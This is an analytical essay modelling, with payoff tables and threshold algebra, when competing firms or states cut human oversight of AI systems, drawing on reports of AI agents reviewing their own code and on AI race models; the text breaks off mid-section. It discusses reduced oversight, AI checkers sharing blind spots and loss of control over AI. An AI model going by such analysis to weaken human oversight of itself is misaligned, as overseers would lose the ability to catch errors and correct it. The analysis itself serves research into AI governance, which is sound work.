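# Weighting Relative Payoffs: When Competitors Start to Cut Human Oversight of AI

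## What the weight on relative standing means

Firms, laboratories and governments are handing a growing share of their work to AI systems, and many of them are competing with others. Human oversight of that work takes time, so a competitor that cuts it can move faster and win customers, contracts or influence from a rival that keeps it. But the competitor also lets more errors through and knows less about what its systems are doing. Whether it should cut oversight depends partly on what it wants. If it cares only about its own results, the harm from errors may outweigh the benefit of speed. If it also minds how well its rival does, it may choose to cut oversight even when the benefit and harm to itself are the same. The relative-payoff weight, w, measures how much it minds. It is the most that a competitor would give up of its own payoff to reduce its rival's payoff by one unit.

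### What oversight consists of and what cutting it saves

A person can oversee delegated work by reviewing it before it takes effect, by approving or refusing single actions, or by stopping the system while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the EU's AI Act, requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A firm whose AI agents write ordinary software largely decides for itself how much oversight to keep.

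Many such firms have already cut some human oversight. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

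When the AI company Anthropic introduced an AI reviewer for program code, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approving changes was "still a human call". By October 2026, the team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was using a classifier to decide whether a change needed approval from zero, one or two people, according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team's goal is to merge most changes with at most one human involved, who may be the author. Wang counts both the time people spend reviewing and the time they spend fixing what bad code breaks, so a cut that only moves hours from reviewing to fixing saves nothing. The team did well by that measure. From June to September, the number of changes it merged more than doubled, and the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent.

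The downsides are harder to measure. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI that AI agents wrote entirely, with human review optional. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time that coding by hand would have taken. But the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up after the agents until they automated much of that work. Review also spreads understanding of the code through a team, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody there keeps a complete picture of the codebase any more. Letting AI check AI adds another risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that if the checker fails in the same ways as the system it checks, the measured quality of checking can look stable while errors accumulate.

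Removing a human check does not always do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product being tested, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the gap is wide. If the automated check catches more than people do, a competitor gains from the switch regardless of how it views its rival, and w is not needed to explain the decision. The weight matters for cuts that hurt the competitor making them, such as removing a human reviewer who would have caught what the machine misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

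Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model the private side of this decision for a single worker, who chooses how often to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check its output. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, and each additional bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. A small difference in how well the worker checks can then change the best choice from delegating with checks to delegating without them. The worker has no rival, and adding one would change the problem.

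### Two competitors with two choices

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for a player. Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to keep human oversight or cut it. If both keep it, each earns 10. A competitor that cuts it loses 5 through errors and lost control, net of any savings on reviewers' wages. This loss is its own cost, c. It also takes 4 from its rival, and this amount is the transfer, t. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

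| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| **A cuts** | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

If only A cuts oversight, A gets 10 − 5 + 4 = 9 and B drops to 10 − 4 = 6. These are material payoffs, meaning what each competitor gets in absolute terms, before any concern for standing.

A best response is the choice that is best for a player given what the other player does. If B keeps oversight, A gets 10 by keeping and 9 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 6 by keeping and 5 by cutting. Keeping is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a Nash equilibrium as an outcome in which no player would have gained by changing only their own move. On material payoffs alone, the only Nash equilibrium here is for both competitors to keep oversight, because each loses 1 by cutting (its own cost of 5 less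 the transfer of 4).

If a cutter takes 6 from its rival instead of 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's dominant strategy leads to an outcome that is worse for both. A lone cutter now earns 11 and a lone keeper 4. Cutting is dominant because it earns 11 rather than 10 if the rival keeps oversight, and 5 rather than 4 if the rival cuts. Both therefore cut and earn 5 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping oversight.

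Suppose only the lone keeper's payoff in the original table changes, falling from 6 to 4, perhaps because customers desert the slower firm altogether. Keeping oversight is still better against a rival that keeps it (10 against 9), but cutting is now better against a rival that cuts (5 against 4). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one where both keep and one where both cut. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In a stag hunt, a player who trusts the other to keep oversight does best by keeping it too. In a prisoner's dilemma such trust does not help, because cutting gives the higher payoff even against a trustworthy rival. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios in the form of games, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption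 of safe practices to the stag hunt. In one of its scenarios, a defence minister weighs a limit on autonomous weapons, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival state holds back.

Cutting corners can be the dominant strategy in a model even when players don't care about relative standing. In the race between two companies in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earns 2.4 in a round against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while safe development earns 1.0 and 0.6. Both companies earn more in a round when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. At the end of the race, a company may lose everything it has earned, with a probability that depends on how often it chose to be unsafe. In the running example, the loss from cutting oversight is immediate and larger than the prize, so any temptation to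 cut comes from the weight on relative standing.

### Why the transfers cancel

When both competitors cut oversight, A takes 4 from B and B takes 4 from A. These transfers cancel, but each competitor still loses 5 by cutting, so its material payoff falls from 10 to 10 − 5 + 4 − 4 = 5. The gap between them is zero, as it was when both kept oversight. An outcome is a wasteful race when everyone has cut, relative positions are the same as before, and every material payoff is lower.

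The size of the transfer does not affect that loss. Two competitors who both cut end up with 5 each, whether t is 6 or 60. A larger transfer only raises the reward for cutting alone and the threat to anyone who does not cut. Competitors can also end up badly off without any misbehavior by the AI systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies people who delegate to AI agents that interact with one another. It shows that the people can do very badly in the only equilibrium of such a game even when every agent is competent and has exactly the same goals as its principal.

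### The utility function and its two notations

To bring in standing, the model needs a second number for each outcome. Utility is what a competitor actually tries to maximise, and here it is

utility = own payoff − w × rival's payoff.

At w = 0 the competitor is indifferent to its rival's payoff, and its utility equals its own material payoff. At w = 1 only the difference between the two payoffs counts. At w = 0.5, A's utility is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 if both keep oversight, 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 6 if A alone cuts, 6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5 if B alone cuts, and 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if both cut. Cutting is now dominant, since 6 beats 5 and 2.5 beats 1.5, yet both competitors would prefer that both keep oversight. The material payoffs are unchanged, so the weight alone has turned a game in which neither gained by cutting into a prisoner's dilemma. The change comes at w = 0.25, the dominance threshold, which the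 next section derives.

The same function has a second reading. Add w × own payoff and take it away again, and the formula becomes

utility = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × (own payoff − rival's payoff).

A competitor with w = 0.25 thus puts three quarters of its concern on its own result and one quarter on its lead. When both competitors make the same choice, the lead is zero, so each has a utility of (1 − w) × 10 if both keep oversight and (1 − w) × 5 if both cut it. For any w below 1, the wasteful race in which both cut therefore leaves both worse off by their own standards. At w = 1, only the lead counts, so they are indifferent between the two outcomes.

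Other writers use a different letter and a different form:

utility = own payoff + k × (own payoff − rival's payoff).

Multiplied out, this is (1 + k) × own payoff − k × rival's payoff. Dividing everything by 1 + k rescales the numbers but leaves the order of the outcomes alone, and Sourbut and colleagues recall the standard result that such a rescaling represents the same preferences. What remains is own payoff minus k/(1 + k) times the rival's, so

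w = k/(1 + k).

A k of 1 therefore corresponds to a w of 0.5, and the threshold w of 0.25 corresponds to a k of one third. Mistaking a published k for a w would overstate the concern for standing, slightly when k is small and badly when it is large. For example, a k of 3 corresponds to a w of 0.75, and no finite k corresponds to a w of 1.

Both notations are linear. They assume that a competitor minds each further unit of its rival's payoff as much as the one before, whether it is ahead or behind. This is a strong assumption about people and organisations, but it keeps the algebra short.

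### Which parts are published

International relations theorists have long debated how much states care about relative gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell) describes two camps. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, and they stress cooperation. Structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains, and they stress conflict. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains do impede cooperation between two actors, but matter much less if the absolute payoffs are not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The material payoffs in the running example are not a prisoner's dilemma, so the first qualification applies. A weight as low as 0.25 can turn the example into one only because the own cost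 is so little above the transfer.

In work on AI, the nearest precedent is a passage in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on competition between two economies. Each maximises its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the other's, which is the utility function above with capability in place of payoff. The passage concludes that both will minimise alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The coefficient does little to produce that result, because safety enters the function only by reducing an economy's own capability. Each economy would therefore underinvest in safety even if the coefficient were zero, so there is no threshold value above which it starts to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts rivalry in the prize. A player that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Raising W lowers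 the loser's own payoff, whereas raising w makes a competitor count its rival's payoff more heavily against its own.

No published model appears to include such a weight in a choice about human oversight. The game-theoretic terms and the utility function in both notations are standard, and a later section adds a disaster taken from AI race models. The payoff table and the thresholds for cutting oversight that follow from it are new. They rest on algebra, and no published work has tested them yet.

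## Finding the threshold for two competitors

In the running example, a competitor that cares only about its own payoff keeps oversight, but one with w = 0.5 cuts it. The weight at which the best choice changes depends only on the four material payoffs. The method for finding this weight works for any two competitors who face the same payoffs and have two choices each.

### Comparing cut with keep

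To find the threshold, we first list one competitor's material payoffs. Game theorists usually label them R when both keep oversight (10 in the example), T for a lone cutter (9), S for a lone keeper (6) and P when both cut (5). From each payoff, we subtract w times what the rival gets in the same outcome. A lone cutter's rival gets S, and a lone keeper's rival gets T.

| | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
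|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | R − wR = 10 − 10w | S − wT = 6 − 9w |
| **Cut** | T − wS = 9 − 6w | P − wP = 5 − 5w |

Then compare the two choices within each column. If the rival keeps oversight, cutting is better when 9 − 6w is more than 10 − 10w, which means that 4w must be more than 1. If the rival cuts, 5 − 5w must be more than 6 − 9w, and again 4w must be more than 1. Both comparisons give a threshold of 0.25. With letters in place of numbers, cutting is the better choice

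- against a rival that keeps oversight, when w > (R − T)/(R − S)
- against a rival that cuts it, when w > (S − P)/(T − P).

Cutting is dominant only if it is better in both cases, so the dominance threshold w* is the larger of the two ratios. At exactly w*, the competitor is indifferent in at least one case.

Each ratio divides what a competitor loses by cutting oversight by what its rival loses as a result. If B keeps oversight, cutting lowers A's payoff by 1 (from 10 to 9) and B's by 4 (from 10 to 6). If B cuts oversight, cutting again lowers A's payoff by 1 (from 6 to 5) and B's by 4 (from 9 to 5). In both cases, A loses 0.25 units for each unit B loses. A will accept a loss of at most w units for each unit B loses, so it cuts when w is above 0.25.

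Both formulas assume that a cut in oversight hurts the rival. If the rival is unaffected, no amount of concern for standing can make a cut worthwhile when it lowers the competitor's own payoff. If the cut helps the rival, perhaps because customers who run into errors switch to the rival, the inequality reverses, and a competitor that cares about its standing has another reason to keep oversight.

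Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), makes the same two comparisons for players who maximise a weighted sum of their own payoff and the other player's. In his Game of Difference, w is the share of a player's concern that goes to its lead over the other. Before any weighting, a player in Taylor's games gains by defecting alone, whereas a competitor in the running example loses by cutting oversight alone. The weight in the running example therefore has to offset that loss before it changes the competitor's choice.

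Taylor also points out that such a player has to know the other's payoffs and measure them on the same scale as its own, which he considers a strong assumption. The threshold depends on this scale. If A recorded B's payoffs in units half as large, the recorded harm to B would double from 4 to 8 and the threshold would fall to 0.125, even though A's preferences had not changed.

### When the best choice depends on the rival

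The two ratios coincide in the running example because cutting lowers a competitor's payoff by 1 and its rival's by 4, whatever the rival does. Changing one payoff can make them differ. Suppose both competitors get 5.5 instead of 5 when both cut, perhaps because errors lose a firm fewer customers when the only alternative is just as careless. The threshold against a rival that keeps oversight is still 0.25, because it doesn't depend on P. Against a rival that cuts, the threshold drops to (6 − 5.5)/(9 − 5.5), or about 0.14.

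A competitor with a weight of 0.2 lies between the two. If its rival keeps oversight, keeping gives it a utility of 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8 and cutting gives 9 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8, so it prefers to keep. If its rival cuts, keeping gives 6 − 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 and cutting gives 5.5 − 0.2 × 5.5 = 4.4, so it prefers to cut. This is a stag hunt. Keeping oversight gains the competitor 0.2 if the rival also keeps and loses it 0.2 if the rival cuts, so it should keep if it thinks the rival will probably keep. At a weight of 0.24, it would have to be about 90 percent sure that the rival will keep.

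Suppose instead that each competitor gets only 4 when both cut oversight, perhaps because each firm's software runs on the other's and their errors compound. The threshold against a rival that cuts is now (6 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 0.4, while the threshold against a rival that keeps oversight stays at 0.25. At a weight of 0.3, a competitor whose rival keeps oversight scores 7 by keeping it and 7.2 by cutting. If the rival cuts, the competitor scores 3.3 by keeping and 2.8 by cutting, so each competitor wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

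Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one competitor cuts oversight and the other keeps it. Each would rather be the one that cuts, and Taylor considers the outcome of such a game hard to determine. A competitor that is unsure of its rival should cut only if it is at least 71 percent confident that the rival will keep oversight, because it gains 0.2 if it is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong.

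| Payoff when both cut | Threshold if rival keeps | Threshold if rival cuts | Game between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Stag hunt |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Chicken |

Between the thresholds, the game is a stag hunt if a competitor loses less by cutting when its rival has already cut than when its rival has not, and chicken if it loses more. This holds as long as a lone cutter ends up with more than a lone keeper. The rival's cut changes the competitor's own loss from cutting and the harm to the rival by the same amount. Because the own loss is smaller, it changes by a larger proportion, so the ratio of own loss to harm rises or falls with it.

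In both games, cutting oversight is dominant when the weight is above the larger threshold, which is 0.25 for the stag hunt and 0.4 for chicken. A forecast that uses only one of the two comparisons can therefore be wrong. In chicken, where the payoff is 4 when both cut, a competitor with a weight of 0.3 would keep oversight if it expected its rival to cut. An analyst who checked only the case of a careful rival would miss this and expect the competitor to cut whatever its rival did.

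### The formula for additive payoffs

The running example is additive, which means that the effects of two cuts simply add up. With a base payoff of b, an own cost of c and a transfer of t,

- R = b
- T = b − c + t
- S = b − t
- P = b − c.

A competitor that cuts loses c − t, and its rival loses t, whatever the rival does. Both ratios become (c − t)/t, so

w* = c/t − 1.

With c = 5 and t = 4, the threshold is 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, which agrees with the longer method. The threshold doesn't depend on the base payoff, so two firms that each earn 1,000 have the same threshold as two that each earn 10, if the own cost and the transfer are the same. It also doesn't depend on the unit used for both competitors' payoffs, because only the ratio of c to t matters. The formula leaves out any damage that a cut does to everyone, which the next section adds.

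The next table holds the own cost at 5 and varies the transfer. If both cut, each gets 5 in every row.

| Transfer (t) | Lone cutter gets | Lone keeper gets | Threshold (w*) | Weights from 0 to 1 at which cutting dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 4 | −0.17 | All |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | All above 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 0.25 | Above 0.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0.67 | Above 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | None |
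| 2 | 7 | 8 | 1.5 | None |

If the transfer is larger than the own cost, the threshold is negative, and cutting dominates even at w = 0, where a competitor is indifferent to its rival's payoff. This happens in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, where the transfer is 6. With a threshold of −0.17, a competitor would keep oversight only if it valued each unit of its rival's payoff at more than 0.17 of a unit of its own.

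If the own cost is more than twice the transfer, cutting does not dominate at any weight up to 1, because a competitor that cuts alone finishes behind its rival. With a transfer of 2, for example, it ends up with 7 and the rival with 8. Taylor states that players who care only about the difference between their payoffs will defect whatever game they start from. That is true of the games he analyses, in which a player who defects against a cooperator always finishes ahead. Here the lone cutter finishes behind, so even a competitor that cares only about the difference keeps oversight.

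Between these limits, the threshold is sensitive to small changes. If the own cost in the running example were a tenth higher, at 5.5, the threshold would rise by half, from 0.25 to 0.375. If it were a fifth lower, at 4, the threshold would be zero. A firm that has cut oversight has also cut one of its ways of learning what its errors cost, so estimating c to within a tenth seems optimistic. Working out the threshold for the highest and lowest plausible values of c and t makes more sense than relying on a single figure.

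### A race does not prove a positive weight

Two competitors in the running example with a weight of 0.5 will both cut oversight and end up with 5 each. The same happens with a weight of zero if the transfer is 6 instead of 4. An observer who sees only the race can't tell these cases apart, because they differ in what a competitor would have earned if it alone had cut or kept oversight, which nobody sees once both have cut.

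*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a race of this kind among firms that care only about their own profit. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to hand from workers to AI, and it saves an amount s on each task it hands over. But workers are also customers. When they lose their jobs, other income replaces only part of their lost wages, so they spend less on the industry's products. Each automated task reduces demand by an amount ℓ in this way. The N firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N, and its rivals bear the rest.

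Automation is therefore the dominant strategy for each firm whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, or equivalently, whenever N is greater than ℓ/s. In the simplest version of the model, where every task is equally easy to automate, each firm then automates everything. If s is also less than ℓ, every firm makes less profit than it would if none had automated, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A monopolist would not automate in that case, because it would bear the whole loss of demand.

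As a made-up example, suppose two firms each start with a profit of 10 and have one block of work to automate. Automating a block saves the firm 3 but destroys demand worth 4, a loss the two firms split equally. A firm that automates alone makes 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, and its rival makes 8. If both automate, each makes 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. Whatever the rival does, automating raises a firm's profit by 1 and lowers its rival's by 2. The firm's own loss is therefore −1, and dividing that by the harm to the rival, 2, gives a threshold of −0.5. These firms would hold back only if they valued a unit of their rival's profit at more than half a unit of their own.

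When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make each further task harder to automate than the last, firms stop short of full automation but still automate more than would maximize their total profit. In an example with values chosen for illustration, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and other income replaces 30 percent of lost pay. With very many firms, each then automates at twice the rate that would maximize total profit.

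Better AI makes the excess larger. If an AI system produces more per task than a person does, each firm also expects to take market share from its rivals by automating further than they do. But all the firms reason this way, so their shares don't change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. The transfers cancel, as in the running example, but here the firms race even though they don't care how well their rivals do.

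The model is about replacing workers, not overseeing AI, and it leaves out errors and lost control. The two overlap when a firm replaces its human reviewers with software. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon (2025) that, as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to motivate people to oversee it well. Since c is net of what a firm saves on reviewers, this added expense would lower c. With a transfer of 4 and a weight of zero, c only has to fall from 5 to below 4 for cutting to dominate.

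Company announcements are therefore little evidence of the weight. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would come to the same conclusion within a year. Block may have wanted to get ahead of its rivals, or it may only have wanted to lower its costs. A cut shows that w is at least as high as the threshold, which is evidence of rivalry only if the threshold is above zero. To infer rivalry, an observer would need to know that the firm expected the cut to leave it worse off, given what its rivals were doing.

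The long debate about whether states seek absolute or relative gains has a similar weakness. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay that draws on Powell's work, argues that the two sides disagree about which preferences to assume, and that evidence about what states do cannot settle this. It adds that when two states divide something of fixed size, such as territory, more for one is always less for the other, so every gain is relative. In that case, a state wants as large a share as it can get, whether its weight w is 0 or 1.

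But the objection does not apply when the threshold lies between 0 and 1, because the two assumptions then lead to different choices. In the running example, a competitor that cares only about absolute gains keeps oversight, and one that cares only about relative gains cuts it. An observer who knows the material payoffs can therefore use the choice as evidence about the competitor's preference.

### Grieco and Snidal on relative gains

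In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco added a weight on relative gains to the prisoner's dilemma. He argued that states try to stop others from gaining on them because they have no higher authority to rely on. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) restates Grieco's utility function as a state's own payoff plus k times its lead over its partner, the same form used in the previous section. Grieco called k a state's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs and held that it is above zero even between allies.

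When both players do the same thing, there is no gap between their payoffs, so the weight changes nothing. When they act differently, the one ahead gains k times the gap and the one behind loses the same amount. In the running example with k = 1, a lone cutter is ahead by 3, so its payoff rises from 9 to 12 and the lone keeper's falls from 6 to 3. The payoffs for both keeping and both cutting remain 10 and 5, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

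The threshold for k is a competitor's own loss from cutting oversight divided by its lead over the other competitor when it alone cuts. In the example, the threshold is 1/3, which is equivalent to w = 0.25.

Grieco was especially interested in agreements that benefit one side more than the other. Suppose that an agreement to keep oversight would give A 10 and B 14, and that without it both would cut and get 5 each. A would gain 5 in absolute terms but end up 4 behind B, so its utility would be 10 − 4k, and it would refuse the agreement once k exceeded 1.25 (a w of about 0.56). Grieco called this an amended deadlock. A would refuse even if it could be sure that B would not cheat, because it prefers that both cut, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that assurance would be enough for A to accept. This can't happen in the running example at any weight below 1, because neither competitor is ahead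 when both keep oversight.

Lieshout objects that the function does not adequately express the realist view, because it conflicts with Grieco's own claim that a state will refuse to cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more. In his example, a state expects 25 from an arrangement in which its partner gets 60. With k = 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. This is above zero, so the state should accept, even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

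This criticism of Grieco is fair, but it also shows why the function is useful here. If states always refused the smaller gain, there would be no threshold to find. Under the function, the state in Lieshout's example accepts the arrangement if k is below about 0.71 and refuses it if k is higher.

Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores what would happen without cooperation. A state may accept an alliance that benefits its partner far more than itself if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The method in this section avoids that problem because it compares each choice with the alternative, given what the rival does.

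Snidal concluded that relative gains are an important justification for treating international politics as a prisoner's dilemma when there are only two actors. The algebra for two competitors is consistent with this. Suppose both do better when both keep oversight than when both cut it, a cut always hurts the rival, and a lone cutter finishes ahead. The threshold is then below 1, and any weight between the threshold (or zero, if the threshold is negative) and 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma.

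His qualification about payoffs that are not already a prisoner's dilemma holds in additive games when the own cost is well above the transfer. For example, with a transfer of 3, a competitor with a weight of 0.5 still keeps oversight.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the competitors cut oversight even at a weight of zero, so a positive weight doesn't change what they do. It does make cutting more tempting. With a transfer of 6, a competitor that cuts while its rival keeps oversight gains 1 in utility at a weight of zero and 4 at a weight of 0.5. Taylor shows that this larger temptation makes cooperation harder to sustain when the same players meet repeatedly.

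## Adding a disaster that every competitor would suffer

In the running example, cutting oversight hurts the competitor that does it but also gives it a gain at its rival's expense. But some failures hurt every competitor. If one firm's unsupervised AI agents cause a serious accident, customers may stop trusting any firm's agents, and regulators may restrict them all. In the extreme case, people permanently lose control of an AI system. The shared harm, h, is the damage that one competitor's cut does to each competitor, including itself. If the damage is uncertain, h is its size times its probability, so a 2 percent chance of losing 200 counts as 4.

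### How shared harm moves the threshold

Suppose each cut in the running example also lowers both competitors' payoffs by 4. If only one competitor cuts oversight, it then gets 5 instead of 9, and the one that keeps oversight gets 2 instead of 6. If both cut, each loses 8 and ends up with −3.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 2, 5 |
| **A cuts** | 5, 2 | −3, −3 |

Whatever the rival does, cutting lowers a competitor's own payoff by c + h − t = 5 and its rival's by t + h = 8. The threshold is the first loss divided by the second:

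w* = (c + h − t)/(t + h) = 5/8 = 0.625.

Without shared harm, the threshold was 0.25, so a competitor with a weight of 0.5 cut oversight. Adding the shared harm makes it keep oversight. If its rival also keeps oversight, its utility is 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 from keeping oversight and 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 from cutting it.

Shared harm appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. It makes cutting oversight more harmful to the competitor, which raises the threshold, but also more harmful to the rival, which lowers it. When the fraction is below 1, the first effect is stronger, because adding the same amount to both moves the fraction closer to 1, though never all the way. The last column of the next table leaves out the rival's share of the harm.

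| Shared harm (h) | Own loss from cutting | Rival's loss | Threshold (w*) | Threshold if the rival's share doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 41 | 44 | 0.93 | 10.25 |
| 400 | 401 | 404 | 0.99 | 100.25 |

A competitor with w = 1 cares only about its lead, which shared harm doesn't change. If it alone cuts oversight, it leads by 2t − c = 3 whether h is 0 or 400, so it would cut oversight however bad the disaster.

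Shared harm matters most to competitors that put a low weight on relative payoffs. With a transfer of 6, a shared harm of 4 raises the weight above which competitors cut oversight from −0.17 to 0.3. Competitors that are indifferent to their rivals (a weight of 0) now keep oversight, while those with a weight above 0.3 still cut it.

### Whether a rival's ruin counts as a gain

The formula treats the rival's share of a disaster like any other loss the rival suffers. If a disaster lowers each competitor's payoff by 4, a competitor with a weight of 0.5 counts its rival's loss as a gain of 2. That seems odd if the disaster destroys them both.

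The alternative is to subtract w times what the rival would have had without the shared harm. Cutting then hurts the rival only through the transfer, and it dominates when

w > (c + h − t)/t = 5/4 = 1.25.

Since w is at most 1, cutting never dominates. Even a competitor that cares only about its lead now keeps oversight. If it alone cut oversight, it would get 5 and count its rival as having 6, so it would consider itself 1 behind.

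The choice between the two formulas determines whether the model predicts a race at weights between 0.625 and 1, so the modeler has to justify that choice. Counting the rival's share of the loss makes sense when the competition continues after the disaster. If an accident costs two firms a year's sales, each still faces a weakened rival, and a firm that wants a weak rival has little reason to care what weakened it. Counting the rival's share makes much less sense when the disaster leaves no market or balance of power in which either side could be ahead.

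A modeller can also count only a fraction λ of the rival's share. The threshold then becomes (c + h − t)/(t + λh). In the example, this is 5/(4 + 4λ), which is below 1 when λ is more than a quarter. The modeller then only needs to judge whether competitors would count more or less than a quarter of their rival's share, which is easier than estimating λ exactly.

### When one cut is enough to cause the disaster

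In the running example, the second cut does as much damage as the first, whereas *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assumes that the first does all the damage. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets a smaller amount, B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear the shared harm once AGI arrives.

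A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than h. If g is smaller, it is a stag hunt, because a country does better at the baseline pace as long as the other stays there too. Accelerating is always better against a rival that accelerates, since the harm will happen anyway.

The countries in this model care only about their own payoffs. Adding a weight w on relative payoffs extends the prisoner's dilemma to cases where g is smaller than h. Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating lowers a country's payoff by h − g and its rival's by h + g, so acceleration dominates when w is above (h − g)/(h + g). For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then g is 2. With a shared harm of 3, the threshold is 1/5 = 0.2. If the rival's share of the harm doesn't count, it rises to 1/2 = 0.5. Leaving out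 the rival's share makes a race less likely but doesn't always rule it out.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster might be more likely if both countries accelerate than if only one does. In that case, a country would have some reason to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. In Tan's model, one country deploys AGI first and the other follows. Suppose that deploying takes 1 from the leader's payoff, and that it has an 80 percent chance of winning the leader a prize worth 3 and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that takes 10 from both countries. The leader expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6. The follower wins nothing and expects −2. Leading is better by 1.4, even though the leader expects a loss. If the disaster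 takes 100 from each country instead, the leader expects −18.6 and the follower −20, so leading is still better by 1.4.

The disaster cancels here for a different reason than at w = 1. The countries in Tan's model don't care about relative standing, but the follower faces the same risk as the leader because the model assumes that if one country doesn't deploy, the other will. If both could hold back, each would get zero, which is better than −0.6. Tan recognises this difference from the RAND model, which is about the choice countries make before a race begins. Which model fits depends on whether a country that waits can expect its rival to wait too.

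The argument is stronger if each country thinks its own AI is the safer one. Suppose the leader believes its rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe. Following then means an expected loss of 3 if the disaster would reduce its payoff by 10, and of 30 if it would reduce it by 100. The advantage of leading grows from 2.4 to 11.4, so a worse disaster gives the country a stronger incentive to deploy first.

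*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### A race between teams that don't know their own strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) combines a shared disaster with a measure of rivalry. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability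 matters more than risk-taking.

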